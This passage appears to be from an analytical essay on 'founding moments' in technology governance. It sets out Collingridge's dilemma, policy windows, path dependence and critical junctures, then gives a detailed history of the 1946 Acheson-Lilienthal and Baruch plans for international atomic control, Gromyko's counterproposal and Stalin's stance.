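# Missed and seized founding moments in the governance of past technologies

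## What is a founding moment, and how can we tell whether one was open?

A founding moment is the early period in which people set, or could have set, the first lasting rules or institutions for a new technology. The idea matters most to those who worry about concentrated control, meaning the power of one state, company or small group to decide, without effective checks, how a technology is used. Such control may be easiest to limit during a window, a limited time in which governments or other bodies could adopt a rule that would be much harder to adopt later. A founding moment need not contain a window, because it may be that nobody could have adopted better rules at the time.

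Four founding moments from the past eighty years differ in who held control, and of what.

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs and the plants to make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. In the Baruch Plan, it offered to hand the dangerous parts of atomic work to an international body, but the Soviet Union did not accept.

By 1953 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had nuclear bombs, and they held most of the material and expertise that other countries wanted for reactors. Over the next four years they and other countries set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

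In the early 1990s the US government, through its contractors, controlled the root of the internet's naming system, the master list computers use to find each top-level domain, such as .com or .fr. In 1998 it handed the daily coordination of names and addresses to a new non-profit corporation, ICANN, but kept final authority over the root.

Facebook, founded in 2004, had a billion users by late 2012. The company decided what to show them, what data to keep about them and which outside programs could connect to its service. Competition and privacy authorities in the United States and Europe had legal powers over the company but used them sparingly.

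### Theories of the window

The standard account of why timing is hard comes from the British historian of science David Collingridge, in *The social control of technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can redirect it cheaply but cannot tell what harm it will do. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes the book's best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that young technologies keep changing, and that their effects become evident only once people have deployed them at scale and built social and economic life around them. By then change is slow and expensive.

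Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can later reverse or correct, rather than to improve forecasting. If he was right, a founding moment can go well even when nobody foresees the harm, provided that the first rules are easy to change later. The dilemma is also more severe in some cases than in others. In 1946 people already knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, but a regulator looking at Facebook in 2006 would have seen a website for students.

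In a 1984 book, the American political scientist John Kingdon asked how issues get onto the government's agenda. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his answer as three separate streams: problems, policies and politics. A policy window is an often brief chance to join them. A new government or a shift in the national mood can open one. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, it closes when the crisis passes, when a key official leaves or when no single alternative emerges. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone can use them, because attention moves to another problem before there is time to work out options from scratch. Somebody therefore needs to have a proposal ready before the window opens.

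Kingdon's policy windows depend on attention, which can return, so a missed chance to pass a privacy law may recur after the next scandal. The stronger claim about founding moments is that a rule becomes harder to adopt in the meantime. Supporting that claim requires a theory of what happens between windows.

Part of the answer comes from *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen 2007), which defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect a particular outcome than they were before or will be afterwards. The period must be short compared with what follows, so a decade may be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but hardly for one a year later. A period can also be critical for one outcome and not another, since a year that remakes a country's party system may leave its courts untouched. If people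 considered a real alternative and narrowly rejected it, the juncture was as critical as one that ended in upheaval. On this view, 1946 could have been a critical juncture even though no international body took control of the atomic bomb.

Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures of how critical a juncture was: how much it raised the probability of the outcome, and how long its effects lasted compared with the juncture itself. A decision made years before the outcome that raises its probability from 10% to 60% can matter more than one made hours before that raises it from 90% to 95%. Nobody can measure these probabilities for 1946 or 1998, and they do not suggest that historians try. They also distinguish critical junctures from tipping points, where a cause builds up slowly until it crosses a threshold. If each year's new users made Facebook's dominance a little more likely, for example,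 there may have been no single year when the choice was open.

### Path dependence and the urn

Path dependence means that early choices become harder to depart from later. Page (2006) complained in *Path Dependence* that scholars had stretched the term to cover almost any process in which someone can claim to find increasing returns. Pierson (2000) uses it more narrowly in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, where each step down a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely because switching to a once plausible alternative keeps getting harder.

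Pierson illustrates this with a Pólya urn. Put one red ball and one blue ball in a very large urn. Draw a ball at random, return it with another of the same colour, and repeat until the urn is full. With *r* red and *b* blue balls in the urn, the chance of drawing red is *r*/(*r* + *b*), and the expected share of red after the draw is

[*r*/(*r* + *b*)] × [(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *b* + 1)] + [*b*/(*r* + *b*)] × [*r*/(*r* + *b* + 1)] = *r*/(*r* + *b*).

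So the expected final share of red is simply the share of red now.

Suppose someone adds one extra red ball to the urn. At the start, this makes two red and one blue, and the expected final share of red rises from 50% to 66.7%. If the urn has already grown to 50 red and 50 blue, the same ball makes 51 red out of 101, and the expected share rises only to 50.5%. Late action could still raise it to two-thirds, but that would take fifty extra red balls instead of one.

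The urn also has something like Collingridge's dilemma, because a single ball affects the final share most at the start, when that share is hardest to predict. Starting from one ball of each colour, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. Starting from 50 of each, red ends up between 40% and 60% in about nineteen trials out of twenty.

Real technologies often tip further than this, until one option has nearly the whole market. The economist Brian Arthur modelled how this happens, and Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example. Some buyers prefer technique A and others prefer B. Each gets a payoff of 10 from their favourite or 8 from the other, plus 1 for every ten people who have already adopted the one they choose. At first everyone picks their favourite, and the market shares vary by chance. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even buyers who prefer B do better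 with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. Undoing this takes a larger subsidy to B as the lead grows. To win back the buyers who prefer B, the subsidy would have to be worth slightly more than 1 at a lead of 30 adopters, and more than 18 at a lead of 200.

The "plus 1 for every ten" in this model can stand for several things, including what makers learn from experience. For communication services, it mostly stands for network effects, the gain in a service's value to each user as more people use it. The telephone is the usual example, and *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) begins with it. In the paper's model, a buyer will pay an amount for the product itself plus an amount that rises with the expected size of the network. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will therefore pay more for its product, which can make it dominate.

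When users of one firm's product can reach users of another's, the firms share one big network and none gains an advantage from its size. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose such compatibility even when society would gain from it, while small firms tend to favour it. A rule that forces rival networks to connect is therefore an obvious candidate for a founding moment, and large firms have strong reason to oppose it.

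The urn model leaves out people's deliberate actions. Nobody can remove balls, as a court does when it breaks up a company or a legislature does when it rewrites a law. Nobody owns the red balls and pays to add more. Nobody can switch to a different urn either, although new technologies sometimes make old monopolies worthless. The figures of 66.7% and 50.5% show the direction of an effect but don't estimate its size in any real case.

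Puffert recounts a related objection from the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who argued that people who can foresee a bad outcome and coordinate will usually avoid it. For instance, the owner of a better product can sell below cost at first and recover the money later. They also disputed the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, citing studies in which the rival Dvorak layout had an advantage of 2% to 6% at most. Puffert replies that people lack this foresight when products are new and markets are untested.

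Pierson answers that however strong the correctives are in markets, they are weaker in politics. Nobody can patent a good institution or raise venture capital against its benefits. Politicians focus on the short term, and most political institutions have decision rules that favour the status quo. Those who hold authority can also use it to change the rules in ways that give them more, so a small early advantage in power may grow into a large one. This last mechanism is the most worrying if the concern is that control will become concentrated, and it has no counterpart in the urn.

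Power matters at the start of a path as well. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Chance events, perhaps a dog running into the road, tip the balance, and soon everyone drives on the same side. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that in Europe political power settled the matter. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of the continent. Their version is the better guide for the governance of technology, where one should look for the few people who could decide and ask what they could have decided differently.

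### Judging what did not happen

The claim that a government missed its chance is counterfactual: it concerns what would have happened if one thing had gone differently. Many historians have distrusted such claims. E. H. Carr compared them to parlour games, and Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, warns of "counterfactuals of convenience", which writers construct to support conclusions they already hold. These are easy to construct about the governance of technology, since anyone who dislikes how Facebook turned out can imagine that a wiser regulator would have made it better.

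Scholars usually constrain counterfactuals with the minimal-rewrite rule, which Levy and others take from Tetlock and Belkin, in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). The rule is to change as little of the real past as possible. Imagining a different American negotiator in 1946 is a small change, but a Stalin who welcomes foreign inspectors is so unlikely that imagining him tells us little about whether the moment was open. Capoccia and Kelemen apply the rule by favouring options that the relevant people considered and narrowly rejected. Levy adds that the best counterfactuals extend only a short way ahead and allow for other people's reactions, which may push history back to its original course. For example, if we imagine a government blocking a merger, we must also expect the company to try another way to the same end.

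Hindsight distorts our judgment of founding moments in two ways. Levy cites evidence that once people know an outcome, they remember it as having been more likely than it seemed at the time, which makes lost alternatives look hopeless. Hindsight can also lead us to blame participants too much, because a danger that is plain now seems to have been plain then. We can correct for both by looking at what the participants wrote and knew before the outcome.

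The choice of cases also introduces bias. Atomic bombs and Facebook are famous because they had such large consequences, and technologies that nobody ever gained much control over rarely get a history of their founding moment. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that studying only the junctures that led to change, and ignoring near misses, weakens any conclusion. Including the IAEA and ICANN, where people did build an institution, helps somewhat, but four famous cases are still not a fair sample. The cases are also not fully independent, since the diplomats who founded the IAEA knew how the talks of 1946 had ended.

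### Five tests of openness

These theories and cautions suggest five tests of whether a window was open.

1. A workable proposal existed, one that people could have put into operation with the means of the day.
2. Someone with the power to adopt it was willing to do so, or would have been after a small change in events.
3. Those who could block it had reason to accept it, or others could have overruled them.
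4. People knew enough at the time to see why the rule was needed.
5. The rule would have lasted, and would have bound the powerful as well as the weak.

A window was fully open only if all five conditions held at once. If each had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 17%. In practice they are not independent, and meeting one of them can make another harder to meet. A rule strict enough to bind the most powerful party gives that party a reason to block it, and weakening the rule to win its consent may leave nobody bound. Much of the argument over the atomic cases is about whether any proposal could have met both conditions.

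A rule that binds the powerful must also bind the body that enforces it, because an international authority can itself concentrate control. An agency that owned the world's uranium mines and the plants that make fissile material would hold more power over atomic energy than any single state does. In practice, whoever controlled a majority of its board would hold that power. Whether this would improve on an American monopoly depends on details that are easy to leave out of a plan: who appoints the board, who can remove it, who inspects the inspectors, and what a state can do if the agency turns against it.

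## What did the 1946 plans for atomic energy propose?

In 1946 the United States proposed an agency with that much power. It took the proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). The General Assembly had created the commission on 24 January, without a dissenting vote, to work out how to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. The founding resolution required the commission to work in separate stages, each building confidence for the next. On security matters it put the commission under the Security Council, where each of the five great powers had a veto. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Soviet Union had accepted the stages, which the Americans wanted, mainly in return for putting the commission under the Council. By July the two governments were quarrelling over both the stages and the Council's role.

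### Why inspection would not be enough

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how to control atomic energy internationally. The committee passed the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. Historians usually call their report the Acheson-Lilienthal Report (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*).

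The consultants unanimously concluded that countries' promises not to build bombs, even if checked by international inspectors, would not be a sufficient safeguard. Most of the steps that lead to a bomb also lead to atomic power, so an inspector who finds a working plant learns very little and must still establish where all of its product goes. The consultants cited an estimate that this would take 300 inspectors at a single diffusion plant, a factory that separates the explosive isotope of uranium from the rest. Those inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working.

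The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also doubted that inspection would attract good enough people, because the work would be policing and auditing, with no research. Inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the people they were watching, and they could hardly look for a factory built on a principle they had never heard of.

National rivalry worried the consultants even more. As long as each country ran its own plants, each would suspect the others of preparing to cheat, and that suspicion was a reason to start a secret programme. The consultants still wanted inspection, but only after other measures had made the inspectors' task much smaller.

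### An authority that would own the mines and plants

The 1946 plans proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium and do all the mining. Any other uranium mine would be a violation from the day it opened, so nobody would need to prove what the ore was for. This looked feasible because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and thorium was useful only to someone who already had uranium.

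Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved one of three problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough fissile material, or making that material into a weapon. Under this test, only the Authority would mine and refine uranium, enrich it, run the reactors that make plutonium, and do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and, after some years, building power stations that burned specially treated fuel. But only the Authority's dangerous plants could make that fuel, and they would generate power too, so Barnard and colleagues expected about half of all atomic power to remain an international monopoly.

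To end the American monopoly on large plants, the Authority would build similar ones in other countries until no country had an advantage. It could not defend the plants against a host country's army, and the consultants thought that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. The balance between countries would protect the plants instead, because if one country seized those on its soil, the others would know at once and could use their own to make bombs.

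So under the plan, a violation would have given other countries warning, followed by an arms race from a roughly equal start. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal in June, said a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Spreading the plants made a violation easier to see, but it also left the violator with less work to do to make a bomb.

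The plan also depended on rich uranium ore being rare. The consultants knew that prospectors would find more, but they relied on geologists' view that high concentrations formed only under very special conditions. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), uranium had proved too abundant by the 1950s for control of the mines to remain workable. An Authority founded in 1946 would have had to redesign its main safeguard within about a decade.

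The consultants said little about who would control the Authority. They suggested that some organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, might oversee it much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. If the Authority suspected a secret site, they proposed that it make its case to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the country concerned for access. They left voting rules and much of the organisation to the negotiators. That was reasonable in a document they described as "a place to begin", but it left open who would check a body with a monopoly on mining uranium and studying bombs.

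### Denatured fuel

The specially treated fuel for the licensed power stations was to be "denatured" uranium or plutonium, meaning uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with another isotope of the same element. The mixture still works in a reactor but works badly, or not at all, in a bomb. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the isotopes because they are chemically alike. The consultants estimated that a country that took the fuel from one large power station would need about two or three years to make a small number of weapons from it.

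Denaturing reassured the public more than the physics justified. On 9 April, twelve experts from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer, issued a clarification, which appears in the Department of State's press notice *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They said that reversing the process would require a plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. Building it and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. But if such a plant already existed in secret, it would be unwise to count on a delay of even one year. They added that some denatured material could still explode, though with much less effect.

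The idea of denaturing was broadly right for uranium, since uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 is useless for a practical bomb until someone enriches it again. It was mistaken for plutonium, because the added isotope, plutonium-240, can set off the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion but does not prevent one. In 1962 the United States tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium. The idea had lost favour long before then. Baruch told the UNAEC that the public had "overestimated" denaturing, and Wu observed in 1972 that it remained undemonstrated in practice.

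The error affected more than one safeguard. If plutonium fuel was dangerous even after treatment, the Authority would have had to run or closely guard many of the power stations that the consultants had meant to leave to others.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman named Baruch as the American representative in March 1946. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties, and the Senate trusted him not to give atomic secrets away. He resented the publication of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report because he thought it reduced him to a messenger boy. When he addressed the UNAEC on 14 June, he kept the Authority and most of its powers but changed the plan in two important ways.

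The greater change concerned punishment, a subject that the consultants had left alone. The speech, Baruch (1946), *The Baruch Plan*, called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. The treaty would fix penalties for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating material suitable for one;
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or worked under its licence;
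- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

Bernard Baruch suggested that individuals might have to answer personally for violations, as German leaders were then doing at Nuremberg. Under his plan, no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator.

The other change gave private and national mining more room. Mining executives had lobbied Baruch against international ownership, and Fred Searls, a mining engineer on his team, doubted that anyone could manage all the world's uranium deposits. So Baruch asked only for "dominion" over raw materials, where the consultants had written of ownership or leases, and let the form of control vary by deposit. According to a later American memorandum, the Authority would own all uranium once it was mined, but national mines could keep operating under its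 controls.

This seemingly minor point weakened the consultants' best argument. They had wanted any mine outside the Authority to be illegal, so that its existence alone would be a warning. If other mines were legal, inspectors would again have to check whether all the ore was going where it should.

The consultants' plan already included an early survey of ores, which would have covered Soviet territory, though some accounts also credit Baruch with demanding one. The consultants wrote that the Authority's first major task must be to find out about the world's raw materials and bring them under control, and that everything else depended on it.

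### Gromyko's counterproposal

The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) was a short treaty under which all parties would renounce atomic bombs, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations severely. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of the speech, adds that any country could sign, including those outside the United Nations.

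Controls would come afterwards. Gromyko proposed that the UNAEC set up one committee on the exchange of scientific information and another to study how to make countries comply. He rejected any weakening of the veto. He said in July that the Soviet Union did not want to leave punishment to each country's own courts. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported him as saying that the Security Council should act against violators and impose sanctions if necessary. But with the veto intact, either the Soviet Union or the United States could have blocked any sanctions against itself. Gromyko also thought that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, which he believed could not guarantee peace and was incompatible with national sovereignty.

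Gromyko's treaty would have required the United States to destroy all its bombs, when the Soviet Union did not yet have any. It also contained little on the harder problem of controlling fissile material. A country could dismantle its bombs and still keep the material and the plants that made it. In 1947 the two sides could not agree on what "destruction" meant. The Soviet Union proposed that the commission's plan include the destruction of all bombs, and the American delegate objected that the real issue was who would control the nuclear fuel inside them.

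### Who would give up what, and when

Both sides said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, so much of the dispute was about the order of the steps. The table compares Gromyko's proposed order with the one Acheson's committee sketched when it sent the consultants' report to Byrnes. The American version fixed only the early control of ores. The consultants left the rest to negotiation, including when the United States would stop making bombs.

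| Plan | When | The United States would reveal or surrender | The Soviet Union would reveal or surrender |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | During the UN talks | The theory that others needed to judge the plan | Nothing |
| American | When the Authority began work, starting with ores | Most other scientific knowledge, but not how to build a bomb; control of its uranium and thorium | The location and control of its uranium and thorium; entry for foreign geologists |
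| American | When the Authority took over production | Its engineering know-how and the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford | Any similar plants it had built; sites for the Authority's plants |
| American | Last | The design of the bomb, the Los Alamos laboratory and its remaining bombs | Any weapons research of its own |
| Soviet | Within three months | All its bombs | Nothing, since it had none |
| Soviet | Within six months | New laws to punish violators | The same |
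| Soviet | Later, with no date | Whatever controls a committee might propose | The same |

If the American plan had broken down after the Authority's survey of ores, the United States would still have had its bombs, its plants and Los Alamos. It would have lost some secrets, but Acheson's committee thought that the first disclosures would save a capable rival at most a year on a five-year programme. The consultants pointed out that the American lead rested mostly on plants and experience, which documents could not transfer. The Soviet Union would have shown foreign geologists where its uranium was and let them travel to find it, and expelling them would not have undone the disclosure.

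This imbalance was partly deliberate. The consultants had required a plan that would leave a country such as the United States relatively secure if it failed. They had not wanted to describe the stages in any detail, for fear of signaling distrust, but Acheson's committee insisted. Vannevar Bush, a scientist on the committee, argued that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept its large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. Truman told Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

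That month Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, attacked the arrangement in a letter to the president that became public in September. He argued that the Russians had only two advantages in bargaining, which were that Americans did not know how far Soviet atomic research had got or what uranium and thorium the Soviets had. Under the plan, they would have to give up both advantages at once, while the United States held back its own knowledge until it was satisfied that the controls worked. Wallace thought that Americans in the Russians' position would have refused too.

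The table supports his main point. He was less fair in suggesting that Washington alone would decide when to move to the next stage. Baruch's speech called for the treaty to set the stages in advance, or at least how one would lead to the next, and the UNAEC later proposed that it should itself judge when each was complete. That would have done little to reassure Moscow, given how the commission was to vote in December. Baruch also never gave a date for destroying the bombs. He promised only that it would happen once an adequate system was operating and punishments were in place.

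Under the American plan, the United States would give up its bombs last and could back out until then. Gromyko's plan required it to give them up first, before countries had agreed on how to check that others were not building bombs in secret. Neither side proposed a sequence in which both would give up something of similar value at every step.

### The dispute over the veto

Baruch's demand on the veto drew more attention than the stages. Acheson and Lilienthal had opposed it before his speech. Wu recounts that their two groups unanimously rejected the idea of sanctions at a meeting with Baruch's team. Acheson thought that if a great power broke the treaty, the remedy would be war or the threat of it. The other powers would decide whether to fight based on their own danger and strength, and a Security Council voting rule would neither force them to fight nor stop them. The columnist Walter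 Lippmann also thought the veto a side issue, for much the same reason. On this view, Baruch's clause added no real protection and gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse.

Baruch's side replied that the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would only give warning of a violation. Lilienthal admitted this, but said absolute security was impossible. Baruch thought the American people ought to know how little protection a warning gave, and that no country would give up its best weapon without some guarantee. If a violator might have a bomb in twelve months, the Council could not spend those months in debate. Removing the veto also had a legal advantage, because a majority of the Council could then lawfully order action against a great power. If a great power could veto such an order, countries that wanted to act would have to do so outside the Council.

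Acheson and Lippmann had the stronger argument about enforcement. The American government had insisted on a veto when it helped draft the UN Charter in 1945, because it would not let others order American troops into action without its consent. Baruch offered to give up the American veto too, for this one purpose, but Washington could expect most of the Council to take its side, so giving up the veto would have mainly hurt Moscow. Baruch's military advisers disagreed about sanctions. Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz, the heads of the army and navy, had doubts, while Carl Spaatz of the air force was in favour.

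Dropping the clause might not have saved the plan. Gromyko also objected to inspection, and he later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". Stalin may not have wanted an agreement on any terms.

### The vote of December 1946

The UNAEC spent the autumn studying technical controls. Its scientific committee, in a report completed in October, found no technical reason to think effective control impossible, but did not consider whether governments would accept it. The commission then drew up a report to the Security Council that largely followed the American proposals and adopted Baruch's concession on mining, under which the Authority would not have to own ore still in the ground.

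At the end of December the commission approved the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Some accounts wrongly place this vote in the Security Council, an understandable mistake since the commission consisted of the Council's eleven members and Canada. A later record of the UN Security Council shows that the Council received the report only after the vote, with a letter dated 31 December. No country had a veto in the commission, but a majority there could only make recommendations. The Council could not agree on the report, and in March 1947 it sent the matter back to the commission.

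## Could Washington and Moscow have agreed to control the bomb?

By the time the UNAEC voted in December 1946, neither government was negotiating seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the American administration had given up hope by mid-1946 and kept talking mainly for propaganda, and that Soviet motives were much the same. If there was a real opening, it probably came earlier, either in 1944, when nobody yet had a bomb, or in the last months of 1945.

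### Bohr's appeals in 1944

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and to start talks on international control. In a memorandum for Roosevelt he warned of an arms race and asked for a full exchange of information, some "guarantee of common security" and cooperation among scientists. He did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement, in what order the steps would come, or what would happen to existing plants and raw materials.

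Neither leader was willing. Churchill expected the bomb to keep the Soviet Union in check and help Britain and America dominate world affairs. He thought that Bohr, by discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens, had come "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Roosevelt let Bohr leave their meeting believing he had made an impression, but mostly came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. That September, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and look into Bohr's activities.

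In the same month, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, told the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years. They feared that too much secrecy would start an arms race with the Soviet Union, and suggested sharing basic science and allowing international inspection. Stimson was not ready for this. In December he told Roosevelt to give the Soviets nothing without a "real quid pro quo", such as more liberal rule inside the Soviet Union.

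It is hard to know what telling Stalin about the bomb would have achieved, because his spies were already reporting on it. The historian David Holloway describes the surviving evidence in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994). Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, wrote reports on intelligence from the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. He and a colleague later based the first Soviet bomb on a spy's description of the American plutonium bomb. Bohr's proposal would therefore have told Stalin little that was new. It would have given away less than Roosevelt and Churchill feared, but its value depended on whether Stalin took it as a sign of good faith.

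### Stimson's covenant

Stimson changed his mind several times over the next nine months. In June 1945 he thought the United States might ask for international control itself, or a settlement in Eastern Europe, in return for atomic information. In July he wanted to make the Soviet Union liberalise before any cooperation. By September he had decided that it would never agree to such terms and that the bomb was too dangerous for the United States to wait. He now proposed approaching Moscow directly about a "covenant" between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviets would refrain from atomic development, while the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb.

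He put this to the cabinet just before he retired, and some of his colleagues thought he wanted to give the Russians the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that retirement may have made him bolder, since he could leave a legacy at little personal risk. Retiring also meant he would not be there to argue for the idea. In surveys that month, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, although 90% thought others would soon build one anyway.

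Even a united cabinet would have struggled to get Stalin's agreement. In August he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and the covenant would have required him to stop it in return for a promise from the only country that had bombs. Stimson did not provide for inspection, so Washington could not have known whether Stalin had stopped. The covenant was unworkable as a treaty, and its best feature was that the three governments would have talked privately before any of them had taken a public position.

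### The Moscow conference of December 1945

According to Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, Secretary of State James Byrnes at first hoped the bomb would win him concessions in his meetings with Stalin and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. When it didn't, he turned to a plan that Bush had sent him in November. Under this plan, a United Nations agency would first spread basic scientific knowledge. Inspection would follow, along with a gradual exchange of information about raw materials and plants. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. State Department officials then loosened the plan so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. This was a more flexible offer than the one Baruch would make six months later.

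Byrnes took the proposal to the foreign ministers' conference in Moscow without first winning over the sceptics in Congress. He left out key passages about the stages when he presented it, which angered Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back. When he came home, senators who felt slighted worked against his policy. He had also annoyed the British by negotiating directly with Moscow, and the French by not inviting them.

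In Moscow, Stalin agreed that the United Nations should set up a commission to study the control of atomic energy. This was the only early approach that both governments accepted. It committed them to talks but set no limits, so Stalin and Truman could both take part while their own programmes went ahead. The United States had also given away some of its bargaining power by then, because Truman, under pressure at home, had publicly committed the country to the principle of international control before Byrnes could ask for anything in return.

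### The spring of 1946

Support for control weakened quickly in February and March. The press reported on Soviet atomic spies in Canada and the United States. The source may have been General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, or someone in the FBI or the Justice Department. In his "Long Telegram" from the American embassy in Moscow, George Kennan described Soviet policy as inherently expansionist and argued against cooperation. The Soviet Union missed a deadline over Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. The consultants finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March, in the middle of all this.

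Cairney and Zahariadis described this problem, in which attention moves on before anyone has worked out a proposal. Secrecy made it worse because, until Hiroshima, the few people who knew about the bomb were busy with the war. Serious work on a plan therefore began months after it might have been most useful.

Truman then picked Baruch as negotiator, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted it. Baruch chose advisers who were his friends and knew little about atomic energy. Meanwhile, Congress was arguing over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American atomic programme, and the spy stories helped those who favoured the soldiers. The historian Barton Bernstein observed that the scientists who might have pressed for a better international plan spent most of 1946 on this fight instead.

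Truman signed the resulting Atomic Energy Act in August. It created a civilian commission, which the scientists wanted, but it also barred the exchange of information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Any early sharing of know-how, as Bush had proposed, now needed the consent of a Congress unwilling to give it.

### What Stalin was prepared to accept

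Much of the best evidence on Soviet policy during the UN talks comes from telegrams that Stalin and Molotov exchanged in the autumn of 1946, which Holloway analyses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. From the General Assembly in New York, Molotov sent Stalin four points for a speech on 29 October. He wanted to put a ban on the military use of atomic energy at the head of a wider disarmament programme. In the speech, he denounced the Baruch Plan as a way to keep the American monopoly and warned that other countries might answer with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

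Soviet scientists and diplomats saw a weakness in this position. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation to the UNAEC, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project. Skobeltsyn complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose verification altogether. Just over two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control" was necessary. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for lacking any provision for international control. He suggested a fifth point that would set up permanent control within the Security Council system, with special bodies to carry out inspections.

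Stalin approved two days later. His only comment was that ordinary disarmament and atomic energy should have separate inspectors, because inspecting disarmament was a temporary job and inspecting atomic energy a permanent one.

This was a real change from June, when Gromyko had called inspection incompatible with sovereignty. Holloway thinks that Stalin wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, and that the obvious method was to attack the Baruch Plan while offering a reasonable alternative. He doesn't read the telegrams as a move towards a deal, though on their own they might suggest one. The timing supports him, since Molotov proposed the fifth point as an answer to American criticism. That point also left the control bodies under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

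In November 1948, after two and a half years of talks, Moscow still put a ban on atomic weapons first. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of translated Soviet papers, includes a draft directive from that month on a scheme to give each country a quota of atomic production. Under the draft, the Soviet delegation was to answer that quotas were useless without a ban.

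Holloway ends his analysis with Gromyko, who had no doubt, forty years later, that Stalin would have insisted on a Soviet bomb. That is a strong statement from someone who had conducted the negotiations, but Stalin did not necessarily tell his diplomats everything, and Gromyko was speaking with hindsight. Gromyko also said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. So Stalin may have insisted on a bomb partly because of how he read the Americans, and a different American policy could have changed that. We can't tell from any telegram so far how much this mattered. Holloway warned in 1994 that the most important collections on Stalin's nuclear policy remained closed, and the later releases from Stalin's papers deal more with tactics at the United Nations than with what he would have accepted.

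### What the Americans thought they had

The American belief that the monopoly would last made failure to reach an agreement seem low-risk. From November 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. He was confident partly because of a secret effort to buy up the world's best uranium ore, which he thought would leave the Soviet programme short of uranium. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought that the Soviets could find enough ore and move much faster, but secrecy rules kept them from making the case, and Truman largely believed Groves.

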